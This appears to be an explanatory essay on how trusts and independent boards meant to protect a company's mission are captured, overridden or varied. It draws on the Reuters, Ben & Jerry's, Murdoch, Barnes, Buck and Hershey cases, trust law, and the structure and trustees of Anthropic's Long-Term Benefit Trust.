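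A trustee who relies on a fee has a reason to avoid a dispute with whoever pays it, and the payer can stop paying once a dispute begins. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that in 2022 the independent directors of the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's accused its owner, Unilever, of stopping their pay after a dispute began.

Part-time trustees also depend on the company's managers for most of their information. Okell could tell the trustees about a takeover bid a week before they must vote on it, using slides her own staff prepared. Even trustees with no loyalty to her might accept the slides' conclusion.

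Friends and relatives find it awkward to oppose each other, and the Wang brothers' children were directors of the brothers' trustee companies. Professional ties are harder to see. A trustee who works in the water industry may hope for a job or a contract from Fenwater.

Finally, using a power can be so risky for trustees personally that they never use it. If they block a sale and the company then fails, many people will blame them, but few will blame them for approving a sale that the board recommended. An owner can also increase the personal risk on purpose. The Ben & Jerry's directors, for example, alleged that Unilever threatened to sue them individually.

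### Boards that choose their own successors

A self-perpetuating body solves part of this problem. If Fenwater's trustees fill their own vacancies, Okell has no formal say after the first appointments, and no trustee needs her approval to stay in office. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also choose their own successors.

But the first trustees' outlook can outlast them. Suppose two of Fenwater's three trustees admire Okell and the third is a sceptic. If a majority fills each vacancy, the two admirers can choose a third admirer when the sceptic retires, but the sceptic alone can never choose an admirer's successor. The board becomes more uniform over time, even though Okell appoints nobody. If each departing trustee named his or her own successor instead, the sceptic could pass the seat to another sceptic, but the admirers could still keep their majority.

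The trustees' outlook can also change in ways the founder did not expect, because each generation chooses successors slightly different from itself. In Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026), Fried argues that anyone designing such a body should imagine successors who are "not as congenial" as its present members.

### Reuters and the Thomson takeover

When the news agency Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it created the Reuters Founders Share Company, whose directors are known as trustees, and gave it a single special share that let it outvote every other shareholder. The trustees had to protect the Reuter Trust Principles, which date from 1941. Under the first principle, Reuters must never "pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction".

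*Recommended Transaction*, Thomson and Reuters' 2007 announcement of the takeover, explains the two rules that supported this principle. The first barred anyone from holding 15% or more of Reuters' shares. The board had to order anyone who did to sell the excess, and the holder could not vote until the sale. Under the second, if anyone obtained or sought control of 30% of the votes, the trustees could cast enough votes to pass or defeat any shareholder resolution. *End of an era*, an article on The Baron, a website about Reuters' history, recalls that four days after the 1984 flotation, Sir Denis Hamilton said the trustees would "forcefully guarantee that no marauder will get control".

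In May 2007 Thomson, a Canadian information company, agreed to buy Reuters for about $17.6 billion. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's holding company, would own about 53% of the combined business. The trustees could have blocked the deal, but they supported it. Unions accused Reuters of "riding a coach and horses" through the principles, according to Press Gazette's *Reuters accused of betraying principles* (2007).

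Pehr Gyllenhammar, the trustees' chairman at the time, called the merger a watershed for the information business. Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, a trustee in 2007 who later became chairman, was blunter. He said in The Baron's *Trust Principles chief* (2013) that Reuters would have continued "down the drain" if the trustees had refused. David Ure, a former executive director of Reuters, replied that the sale may well have been right but was not a fire sale. The trustees could also cite the fifth principle, which says that Reuters should spare no effort to develop its business and keep its leading position. If the merger was the best way to do that, they could not fully satisfy both principles.

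In return for exempting Woodbridge from the limits while the Thomson family controlled it, the trustees won several safeguards:

- The principles would apply to the whole combined business, and the 15% limit would still bind everyone else.
- Woodbridge would use its votes to support the principles and tell the trustees in advance how it planned to vote. If they objected and the two sides could not agree, the shareholders' meeting would wait for binding arbitration.
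- The company would brief the trustees regularly and consult their chairman before appointing or dismissing the editor-in-chief.

Thomson also promised to keep the independent process for choosing trustees. In December 2009 the Founders Share Company announced that it had appointed Pascal Lamy, then head of the World Trade Organization, to its board (Thomson Reuters, 2009).

In return for these promises, the trustees gave up much of their voting power. They kept a veto over changes to the provisions that protect the principles, but on most other questions they could no longer outvote the controlling shareholder, Woodbridge, and would instead have to persuade an arbitrator that its vote was inconsistent with the principles.

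The trustees had the votes to stop the deal, so no owner overrode them. There is little evidence that Thomson captured them, and it had to make concessions to win their support. It is more plausible that Reuters itself influenced them, since its board unanimously recommended the sale and the trustees presumably learned about the company's prospects mainly from its managers. It is unclear from this episode whether the trustees would have refused a buyer that the board favoured and they disliked.

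The trustees probably exercised reasonable judgment, but they set aside a rule that was supposed to allow exceptions "at no time." Reuters journalists protested in an open letter (quoted in The New York Sun's *Thomson Wins Approval for $17.6B Takeover of Reuters*), but the deal went ahead.

### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's refused to follow the company's owner, Unilever. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the company in Vermont in 1978 and made it known for progressive causes. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two sides agreed on a board with eleven seats. Unilever filled two, and independent directors, initially drawn from the old board, held the other nine.

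Fried and Reiter explain that the independent directors elected their colleagues by majority vote, and that only they could request the removal of an independent director. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (Van den Hoek, 2025) describes a rotating structure in which each departing member appoints a successor. On either account, Unilever owned all the shares but could not choose most of the board.

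The board was primarily responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom the staff reported.

For two decades the board and Unilever kept most of their conflicts private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board says it objected that this would harm the local economy, and that Unilever backed down.

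#### The decision on Israel

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract after 2022. The chief executive added a line saying the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not agreed to this, and sent its own statement to NBC because the chief executive controlled the company's website. Fried and Reiter argue that Israeli law made it impossible to leave the West Bank without leaving Israel.

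At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, but the announcement may explain only part of the fall because the company also released disappointing results at about the same time.

In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit with the licensee, Avi Zinger, by permanently giving him the rights he needed to run the business in Israel and the West Bank. This left the directors, who had tried to end those sales, with less power over them than before. They sued Unilever, and a settlement that December included two payments of $2.5 million for human rights groups. They sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement and blocked their public statements. Unilever denied the claims.

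#### The owner changes the board

In June 2025, Unilever cut off funding to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the ice cream maker's charitable arm, saying that the foundation's trustees had resisted basic oversight. That December, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a 19.9% stake.

New bylaws limited Ben & Jerry's directors to nine years, including years already served. This disqualified Anuradha Mittal, who had chaired the board since 2018, and two colleagues. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that by January 2026 only two directors remained, both linked to Magnum or Unilever. The directors who sued called this a purge, while Unilever called it a lawful application of the rules, according to BakeryandSnacks'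 *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

On 21 August 2026 federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. But he allowed the directors to challenge the new eligibility rules, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), so the legality of the term limits remained open.

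Days later, Ben & Jerry's appointed three new independent directors and said it intended to replace the foundation. Cohen argued that the company had added the directors improperly (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). A company spokesperson said the appointments complied with the merger agreement.

In September Magnum filed counterclaims accusing Mittal of appointing friends to the board and steering about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer said the counterclaims were part of a campaign to intimidate her over her advocacy for Palestinian rights, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

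#### Defeat, and perhaps capture later

The independent directors defied Unilever in 2021 at great cost to the company, so Unilever had not captured them. They lost because Unilever controlled the chief executive and the money, and found a way to transfer the Israeli business without them.

It is harder to say whether the directors' decision was reasonable. Fried and Reiter think that it fell outside the company's historical mission, which focused on matters such as sustainability and philanthropy, and that it breached the charter's requirement to be "nonpartisan". But the mission statement also mentions eliminating injustice in "international communities", so the directors could argue that their decision fell within it. Fried served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes, which may have affected his view. He and Reiter conclude more generally that boards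 like this can harm both investors and their own mission.

Magnum's accusations against Mittal are still only one side's claims in a lawsuit. If they are true, the board may also have come to serve its chair's interests, which would be capture by someone other than the owner.

Van den Hoek concluded in spring 2025 that the independent board had protected the social mission better than contractual promises had. The board did last for 25 years, but the bylaw changes later in 2025 weaken this conclusion, because a board's right to choose its own members is of limited use if the owner can decide who is eligible.

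The new directors may be more vulnerable to capture, because the company they are supposed to restrain selected them and they know what happened to their predecessors. They may well have strong views of their own, though. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) lists their experience in areas such as civil rights and free speech. Refusing Magnum something it badly wanted would be good evidence of their independence.

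### Remedies and their weaknesses

Term limits keep trustees from spending decades growing close to the people they are supposed to check. But new trustees know less and rely more on the managers' briefings. An owner who can introduce a limit later can use it to remove trustees who oppose them. Okell's trust instrument could prevent this by setting a single eight-year term from the start and barring anyone from shortening a serving trustee's term. Trustees would also have no reason to please her in the hope of being reappointed.

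Okell could break the link with the founder's first choices by letting a court, the attorney general or the forty towns choose the trustees. But a court that knows nobody suitable may ask Okell for names, and an appointer with its own interests can capture the trustees too. The towns, for example, might choose trustees who promise low fees now and neglect the software the towns will need in ten years.

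Trustees with their own budget and staff can hire engineers and lawyers who don't report to Okell, but the money needs to be beyond the company's control. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation relied on payments of about $5 million a year, and in July 2026 it said its operations were at risk unless its funding was restored. Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation. Harvey (2026) reports both positions in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*.

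An endowment at the start would have prevented this, but trustees with guaranteed money can waste it or favour their own causes. Ben & Jerry's says an auditor approved by the foundation's trustees found weak financial controls and conflicts of interest. Fenwater's trustees would need regular audits as well as an endowment.

Requiring trustees to publish their votes, reasons and contacts with the founder would help outsiders tell whether they agree with the founder or have been captured. Ellemann-Jensen gave his "down the drain" explanation five years after the Reuters takeover, when nobody could use it to challenge the decision. But lawyers can draft reasons that reveal very little, and some honest reasons contain trade secrets. Publication also achieves little unless someone who reads the reasons can act on them.

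These measures do not make a drastic power any easier to use. Trustees who can only approve or block a sale will usually approve it. They are more likely to use a smaller power, such as delaying a vote for a month or sending a dispute to an arbitrator. The Reuters trustees gained the right to take disputes with Woodbridge to arbitration. But an owner can wait out a delay, so Fenwater's trustees would still need the votes to block a sale afterward.

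## Changing or ending an irrevocable trust through courts, consent and legislation

Even if Okell left Fenwater's votes with independent trustees, the terms that bind those trustees could change. Beneficiaries can sometimes end a trust, judges can rewrite parts of it, and legislatures can change the law that governs it. Lawyers call any change to a trust's terms after its creation a variation.

### When the beneficiaries want to end the trust

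The English rule comes from *Saunders v Vautier*, decided in 1841. Richard Wright had left East India stock in trust for his great-nephew, Daniel Vautier, and told the trustees to save the dividends until Vautier turned 25. Vautier asked for everything at 21. The court gave it to him because nobody else had an interest in the stock for the delay to protect.

The same rule applies to groups. If all the beneficiaries are adults of sound mind and are together entitled to the whole property, they can jointly demand it, whatever the settlor wanted. Okell's adult children could have ended an English trust made for them alone and sold the shares, even if she had forbidden a sale.

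American courts give the settlor's wishes more weight. In *Claflin v Claflin* (1889), a father's will gave his son $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. The son sued for the balance soon after he turned 21. The highest court of Massachusetts ruled against him, reasoning that a man may attach whatever lawful conditions he likes to his own gift. The case led to the rule that beneficiaries cannot end a trust early if doing so would defeat a material purpose of the settlor.

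*Claflin* makes an American trust harder to undo, but it protects the settlor's plan whether or not it is good. The English rule leaves the decision to living people who bear the consequences.

### Consent on behalf of people who cannot give it

Many family trusts include children and people not yet born, who cannot consent to changes. In 1954 the House of Lords held that English judges had no general power to approve changes on their behalf. Parliament gave judges that power in the Variation of Trusts Act 1958. A court can now consent for children, for adults who lack mental capacity, for the unborn, and for people who might become beneficiaries later, such as a future spouse. With one narrow exception, it must find that the change benefits the people for whom it consents. It cannot consent for a competent adult beneficiary who refuses.

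The benefit need not be financial. In *Re Weston's Settlements* (1968), the Court of Appeal refused to let a family move its trusts to Jersey to save tax, partly because Lord Denning thought the children would be better off growing up in England. The settlor's wishes matter much less. In *Goulding v James* (1996), a woman had written her will so that her daughter could not take the capital. The daughter and grandson proposed to divide most of it between themselves and set aside a tenth for any great-grandchildren. The Court of Appeal approved, because the great-grandchildren would gain more than they gave up and the adults could do as they liked with their own interests.

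A pure purpose trust cannot be changed under either *Saunders* or the 1958 act, because it has no beneficiaries who could consent or on whose behalf a court could consent.

### The Uniform Trust Code

The code puts most of the American rules in sections 411 to 417. States have altered many of the details.

| Section | Who must agree or act | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| 411, with the settlor | The settlor and all the beneficiaries; some states also require a court's approval | Nothing, even if the change defeats a material purpose |
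| 411, without the settlor | All the beneficiaries and a court | The change would not defeat a material purpose |
| 412 | A court | Circumstances the settlor did not anticipate, and a change that would further the trust's purposes; for administrative terms, it is enough that the existing ones are impracticable, wasteful or harmful to the trust's administration |
| 413 | A court | A charitable purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful |
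| 414 | The trustee alone if the trust is worth less than $50,000, otherwise a court | The trust is too small to justify its costs |
| 415 | A court | Clear and convincing evidence of a mistake in the terms |
| 416 | A court | The change serves the settlor's tax objectives and probably fits what the settlor intended |
| 417 | The trustee, after giving notice | Combining or dividing trusts would harm neither the beneficiaries' rights nor the trust's purposes |

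Under section 411, it matters whether the settlor is still alive, because the rule in *Claflin* protects the settlor's purposes and a settlor who consents can waive it. A founder who regrets an irrevocable gift to her children can therefore recover it if they all agree. If one beneficiary objects to a change that does not need the settlor's consent, a court can still approve it as long as the objector's interests are adequately protected.

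This section does not cover charitable trusts, so Okell and her trustees cannot end Fenwater's by agreement. She can ask a court to redirect the gift under section 413, but she has to prove her case, and the attorney general can oppose her.

The rule on administrative terms in section 412 could matter more. A judge may treat a ban on selling shares as an instruction about managing property, even though the founder who wrote it sees it as part of the trust's purpose. Joseph Pulitzer's will barred his trustees from selling the company that published *The World*, a New York newspaper, under any circumstances. In 1931 the paper was losing so much money that a New York judge let the trustees sell it to save the rest of the trust. The buyer closed the paper. If Fenwater ran into similar trouble, a judge might also allow its sale despite a ban.

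### Delaware's methods

Delaware offers several ways to change a trust without going to court, and some of them work for purpose trusts.

| Method | Who must act | Main limit | Available to a purpose trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modification by consent | The living settlor, all fiduciaries, all beneficiaries and, in a purpose trust, every serving enforcer | The instrument can forbid it | Yes, even to change the purpose |
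| Nonjudicial settlement | Everyone whose interest it would affect, including every serving enforcer of a purpose trust | It cannot defeat a material purpose unless the settlor joins | Yes, but apparently not to change the purpose |
| Decanting | The trustee | The trustee must already have power to pay out the property to beneficiaries | Probably not, if the trust has no beneficiaries |
| Merger | The trustee | It cannot materially change certain terms on who receives the property | Probably, for administrative terms |
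| Change of purpose by the Court of Chancery | The court | The purpose must be unlawful, or the trust must no longer serve any purpose | Yes |

Modification by consent is the broadest method. According to *Delaware's Modification by Consent Statute*, the state enacted it in July 2016, and it allows wholesale changes, including ending the trust. The people involved can add any term that a new trust could lawfully contain on the day they sign. Under the Delaware Code, no fiduciary has a duty to consent, so an honest trustee can safely refuse. The settlor must be alive, though an agent or guardian can sometimes sign for them. Okell's death would therefore make her trust harder to change.

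The Delaware Code's *Modification of trust by consent while trustor is living* (2019) let the parties amend a trust despite anything in the instrument "limiting or prohibiting amendment". The current text lets a founder expressly prohibit such amendments, but merely calling the trust irrevocable would probably not be enough to prevent them.

A nonjudicial settlement is a binding agreement about a trust among the people with an interest in it. They can use it to interpret the trust's terms, set a trustee's pay, or appoint and remove trustees. Young Conaway (2017), a Delaware law firm, considered it an important open question whether they could also use it to modify the trust, since the legislature had rejected a draft that specifically allowed this. The current statute on modification by consent suggests that they can, because it lists settlement agreements among the ways to modify a trust.

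They probably cannot change a trust's purpose this way. The Delaware Code allows such a change only by consent modification or through the court, regardless of any other law. But if the trustees and an enforcer can agree on what the purpose means and who should serve as trustee, they may have little need to change it. For example, they could interpret "keep Fenwater independent" as allowing a sale to a friendly buyer.

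Decanting allows a trustee who has power to pay out the trust's property to move it into a second trust with different terms. The trustee needs no consent unless the instrument requires it. Under the statute as Counsel Stack reproduces it, the second trust may benefit only people whom the trustee could have paid from the first. That requirement is hard to apply to a trust with no beneficiaries. The law firm Fox Rothschild describes a recent case in which the Court of Chancery treated a decanting as a "null act" because the trustee had no present power to pay out the capital. Fenwater's trustees, whose job is to hold shares and vote them, would probably be unable to decant for the same reason.

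Merging trusts may be easier. The law firm Morris Nichols explains that trustees already used mergers to change administrative terms, and that since July 2026 they can create an empty trust with the terms they want, merge it into the old one, and run the old trust under the new terms. The firm presents this as a convenience, and for a family's investments it probably is. But in a trust that exists to vote shares, the administrative terms may include how trustees reach decisions and who succeeds them. A court could well stop trustees who used a merger to entrench themselves, because they must use the power for its proper purpose, but someone would have to bring the case.

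The Court of Chancery may also authorise a sale if the instrument lets the trustees sell only with someone's consent and that person withholds it unreasonably. The court must think that the sale is best for the trust and for the people with a beneficial interest, which makes the rule awkward to apply to a purpose trust. The court cannot use this power if the instrument prohibits the sale outright. A founder who relies on a protector's veto to keep a company independent may therefore have weaker protection than one who forbids a sale.

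### The Murdoch family trust

The Murdoch family trust held the family's voting shares in Fox Corporation, which owns Fox News, and News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*. Murdoch's former wife insisted on the trust when they divorced, according to *Rupert Murdoch's 1999 Divorce Put the Empire Into a Trust* (Beren, 2026). After his death, his four eldest children, Prudence, Elisabeth, Lachlan and James, would have equal votes. His two youngest daughters, Grace and Chloe, had a share of the wealth but no vote. The trust was irrevocable, but Murdoch could amend it if he acted in good faith and for the sole benefit of his heirs.

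Lachlan ran the companies and shared his father's conservative politics. James and Elisabeth were less conservative, and with Prudence they would be able to outvote him. NDTV's *Rupert Murdochs' Settlement Leaves Favoured Son Atop Family Media Empire* (2025) reports that Murdoch set out in 2023 to change the trust and put Lachlan in charge. According to Fortune (2024), he argued that this would make all his children richer.

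The case went to a court in Reno, Nevada, which sealed the file and at first concealed that the case existed. Murdoch and the four children testified over several days in September 2024. That December the probate commissioner, Edmund Gorman, recommended against the change in a 96-page opinion. He found that Murdoch and Lachlan had acted in bad faith, and called the plan a "carefully crafted charade" to make Lachlan's position permanent. According to PBS, he also found that they had pursued this "regardless of the impacts" on the companies or the beneficiaries. Murdoch's lawyer said Murdoch and Lachlan would appeal.

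They bought out the other three instead. Fox Corporation (2025) announced on 8 September 2025 that Prudence, Elisabeth and James would leave the trust for cash and sell any shares they held personally. The three also accepted a long-term ban on buying shares in either company. New trusts for Lachlan, Grace and Chloe now own the remaining shares through a company called LGC Holdco. Lachlan alone controls how LGC Holdco votes until 2050, through a managing director he appoints. He has about 36% of the voting shares in Fox and 33% of those in News Corp.

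The three departing children received $1.1 billion each, or $3.3 billion in all, according to Bloomberg Law's *Murdoch’s $3.3 Billion Succession Deal Hands Lachlan Control* (2025). OPI Insider (2025), which publishes data from company filings, shows that LGC Holdco paid their trusts about $1.99 billion for voting shares in the two companies. Most of the rest presumably came from a sale of other voting shares to the public.

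The $3.3 billion was payment for the three heirs' shares as well as their votes, and the published figures do not show what the votes alone were worth. The filings imply that the shares sold to LGC Holdco and to the public made up half of the family trust's voting shares in Fox, which is what three of six equal heirs would own.

Because the trust was irrevocable, Murdoch could not take his children's future votes without their agreement, and Gorman's ruling strengthened their bargaining position. But the trust existed for their benefit, so they were free to sell. Anyone who had hoped that the three would one day change Fox News had no legal interest in the trust. The public could not follow the dispute for most of its duration because the lower court had sealed nearly everything. In *The New York Times Company v. The Second Judicial District Court* (FindLaw), the Nevada Supreme Court held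 in December 2025 that this was wrong, noting that the trust controlled a major news business. Colliander (2026) reports in *Hemliga handlingarna avslöjar spelet bakom Murdochs tronskifte* that Gorman's opinion became public in August 2026, almost a year after the settlement.

A purpose trust is harder to buy out because nobody owns an interest they can sell. A trustee who took money for consenting to a change would breach the duty of loyalty. The enforcer is the weak point, because an enforcer may not owe fiduciary duties. Okell released her friend Marsh from fiduciary duty when she made him enforcer of her Delaware trust, so it is less clear that the law would stop him from taking money for his consent.

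### Barnes, Buck and Hershey

Charitable trusts can last for ever, so courts have long had a way to update them. Under cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible", a court redirects a charitable gift to a similar purpose when the original one fails. American courts also let trustees depart from administrative terms that get in the way of the purpose, under a doctrine called deviation. Deviation usually requires less proof than cy-près, so a clause is usually easier to change if a judge sees it as a means to the settlor's aim rather than as the aim itself.

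Albert Barnes opened a foundation near Philadelphia in the 1920s to teach people how to look at art. It owned one of the world's great collections of modern painting. His trust barred the trustees from lending or selling the pictures and required them to leave each one where it hung when he died. He also arranged for Lincoln University, a historically Black university nearby, to nominate four of the five trustees.

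By 2002 the foundation was running out of money. Three large charities offered to help raise $150 million if it moved to central Philadelphia and enlarged its board. The state attorney general supported the plan, and Lincoln dropped its opposition while the state was offering it more funding. In December 2004 a Pennsylvania judge approved the move. He reasoned that the location was a means of teaching and that the school might not survive where it was. The new building opened in 2012 with copies of the old rooms, where the pictures hang as Barnes arranged them.

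People still disagree about whether this respected Barnes's wishes. Supporters can fairly say that the school could not teach anyone if it went bankrupt. But the donors made their money conditional on the move, so they helped to decide which solutions the foundation could afford. The judge also approved a board of fifteen on which Lincoln nominates only five members, so Barnes's choice of who would control the foundation after him did not last either.

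When Beryl Buck died in 1975, she left oil shares worth about $10 million in trust to help the needy and serve other charitable purposes in Marin County, California. A takeover of the oil company soon multiplied their value, and by the mid-1980s the trust held several hundred million dollars. Marin was one of the richest counties in the country. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, asked a court to let it spend some in poorer counties nearby, arguing that Buck could not have foreseen how large the trust would become.

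The attorney general and the county opposed the request. In 1986, after a trial of about six months, the judge refused it. He held that cy-près requires a purpose to be impossible or impracticable to carry out, and that it was not enough that the money could be used more effectively elsewhere. The San Francisco Foundation gave up the trust, and a new foundation in Marin took over.

The Uniform Trust Code later added "wasteful" to the grounds for cy-près. This might have helped the San Francisco Foundation, though Marin still had people in need. Delaware's test is stricter than both the Code's and the earlier one, since a trust that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a rich county still serves a charitable purpose.

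Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, founded a school for orphan boys in Pennsylvania in 1909 and later gave its trust most of his shares in the Hershey company. In 2002 the trust held about 77% of the company's votes, and the company's shares made up more than half of the trust's wealth. The trustees decided to sell, as the trust deed allowed, because depending so heavily on one company was a large risk for the school. Wrigley, the chewing gum company, offered $12.5 billion for Hershey, far more than its market value before the news of a sale.

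Hershey residents feared job losses and protested. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale because it could harm the community. The judge granted a temporary injunction in September 2002, and the trustees voted 10 to 7 to abandon the sale. Pennsylvania then passed a law requiring trustees in this position to consider the community and to notify the attorney general before selling control.

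This is encouraging for Fenwater's forty towns. The people of Hershey were not beneficiaries and could not vote on the sale, but an elected official took up their cause and won. But the orphans, for whom the trust existed, lost a chance at safer finances for their school. An attorney general facing an election may give more weight to the interests of voters than to those of children in a boarding school or towns in another state.

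In all three cases the court reached the result the attorney general wanted. Three cases prove little, but the attorney general is often the only party with a clear right to oppose the trustees, and judges listen to attorneys general. Attorneys general in California and Delaware later used the same kind of supervisory power over OpenAI.

### Legislatures and confiscation

A charter or trust instrument has force only because the law gives it force. In 1816 the New Hampshire legislature tried to take over Dartmouth, a private college with a royal charter from 1769 and a board of twelve trustees who chose their own successors. Its law raised the number of trustees to 21, let the governor appoint the additional ones, and created a board of overseers with a veto. The old trustees sued William Woodward, the college's treasurer, who had sided with the state and kept the college's records and seal.

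In *Dartmouth College v Woodward* (1819), the United States Supreme Court ruled for the old trustees. It held that the college's charter was a contract, and that the US Constitution therefore barred the state from passing a law that impaired it. The college kept its self-perpetuating board, and the ruling was a major victory for founders who wanted their arrangements to last.

But Justice Story wrote in a separate opinion that a legislature could reserve the right to change a charter when granting it. States soon began to do so routinely. Delaware's corporation law makes the legislature's power to amend that law part of every company's charter. If the legislature changed the voting rights attached to Fenwater's shares, Okell's trustees could not rely on *Dartmouth*.

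The constitutional protection for contracts has also weakened. In *Sveen v Melin* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld a Minnesota law that automatically cancelled a divorced spouse's right to life insurance money, even under policies bought before the law existed. The court asks whether a law substantially impairs a contract and, if so, whether it is a reasonable way to serve an important public purpose.

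Legislatures routinely change old trusts without much notice. Delaware's 2025 act on purpose trusts applies to "trusts whenever created". A founder who signed a Delaware purpose trust in 2015 could not have known that the state would adopt modification by consent the next year.

Governments have also taken endowments outright. In medieval England, rich people endowed chantries, an early kind of perpetual purpose trust that paid priests to pray for the founder's soul. In 1547 Parliament dissolved more than 2,000 of them and gave their property to the Crown, partly because the new Protestant government considered such prayers superstitious and partly because it needed money.

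Cy-près has served the same end in the United States. In 1887 Congress dissolved the corporation of the Mormon church in the Utah territory, largely to suppress polygamy, and seized much of its property. The Supreme Court upheld this in 1890, reasoning that the government could redirect the property to lawful charitable purposes because the church had used it partly to promote an unlawful practice. In the 1890s, after the church had renounced polygamy, Congress returned what remained.

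The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. That protects the value of a trust's property but not the trust's control over it. If a state took Fenwater this way, the trustees would receive a large sum of money but would no longer have a water company to keep safe and affordable.

A legislature can also protect people whom a trust has failed. If Fenwater's trustees let the company double its fees and the attorney general did nothing, the towns could ask their state to cap what Fenwater may charge. The cap would bind the company no matter who held its votes, but the legislature could later repeal it.

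## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gave a purpose trust the right to choose most of its directors. The trust has no end date, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. But the trust's original terms also included rules for undoing it, which let other people change its powers without the trustees' consent. Who can make these changes seems to have changed when Anthropic went public in November 2026.

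### What the trust can do

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020. Their first investment documents, from 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would start electing directors in 2023. The company used the time in between to look for weaknesses in the plan, and turned the committee into a trust.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of the company's outside lawyers, describes a purpose trust under section 3556 of Delaware's code, with five voting trustees. A Delaware trust institution also serves as administrative trustee, with just enough power to keep the trust under Delaware's law and courts. The trustees must use their powers for the trust's purpose, which is to ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of people its conduct affects. The mission is to develop and maintain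 advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

The trust holds a special Class T share that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The share carries no vote on other matters and no claim on profits. Fenwater's trustees, by contrast, can vote on everything that comes before shareholders, including a sale of the company.

In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic said it wanted the trust as a shareholder because AI may seriously harm people who never agreed to the risk, through anything from security threats to economic disruption. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may take those people into account, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. The trust was meant to give a majority of the board a reason to consider people other than shareholders. Anthropic expected it to focus on extreme risks, for example by ensuring that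 the company's leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic dangers instead of rushing to be first to market.

Anthropic's share prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The trustees give advice and choose the people who supervise the managers.

Anthropic must notify the trust before taking certain steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous reading of the company's charter, gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable AI model and transferring a majority of the shares. An earlier version of the charter required five calendar days' notice for a transfer of shares with half or more of the votes. The trustees cannot veto such a step, so they would have to persuade their directors to stop it.

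The trustees can also ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse to protect customers' confidential information, or if the effort would clearly outweigh the benefit. Anthropic's trustees have a better right to information than Okell's do, but they still have to know what to ask for.

### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a yearlong search. They were Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, who ran global health and development charities; Zach Robinson, who ran the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety.

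Trustees serve one-year terms, and the serving trustees elect their successors. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, but need not follow them. The founders therefore cannot get rid of a trustee by declining to renew a term, as Okell could if she controlled renewals. However, a majority of the trustees could drop a dissenter within a year by not re-electing them.

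Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and the trust took months to replace them. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had become a trustee. He had left by late October, when *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed four trustees and an empty seat. Shah, the chair, was the only one of the original five still serving. The others were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security and joined in October.

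These trustees are distinguished, and their reputations do not depend on Anthropic. But unlike Christiano, none of them made a career in AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. Trustees who cannot judge for themselves whether a model is dangerous must ask someone who can, and the experts who know most about Anthropic's models work for Anthropic.

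### A majority reached late and soon lost

The trust's right to elect directors grew in stages, from one of five directors to two and then three. According to charter text quoted in a discussion of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* on the forum LessWrong, the last stage would begin on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The company met the fundraising condition first, and AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, written in 2024 by a critic who had obtained the charter from the state of Delaware, reports that the trust would gain its second seat in July 2024 and its third that November.

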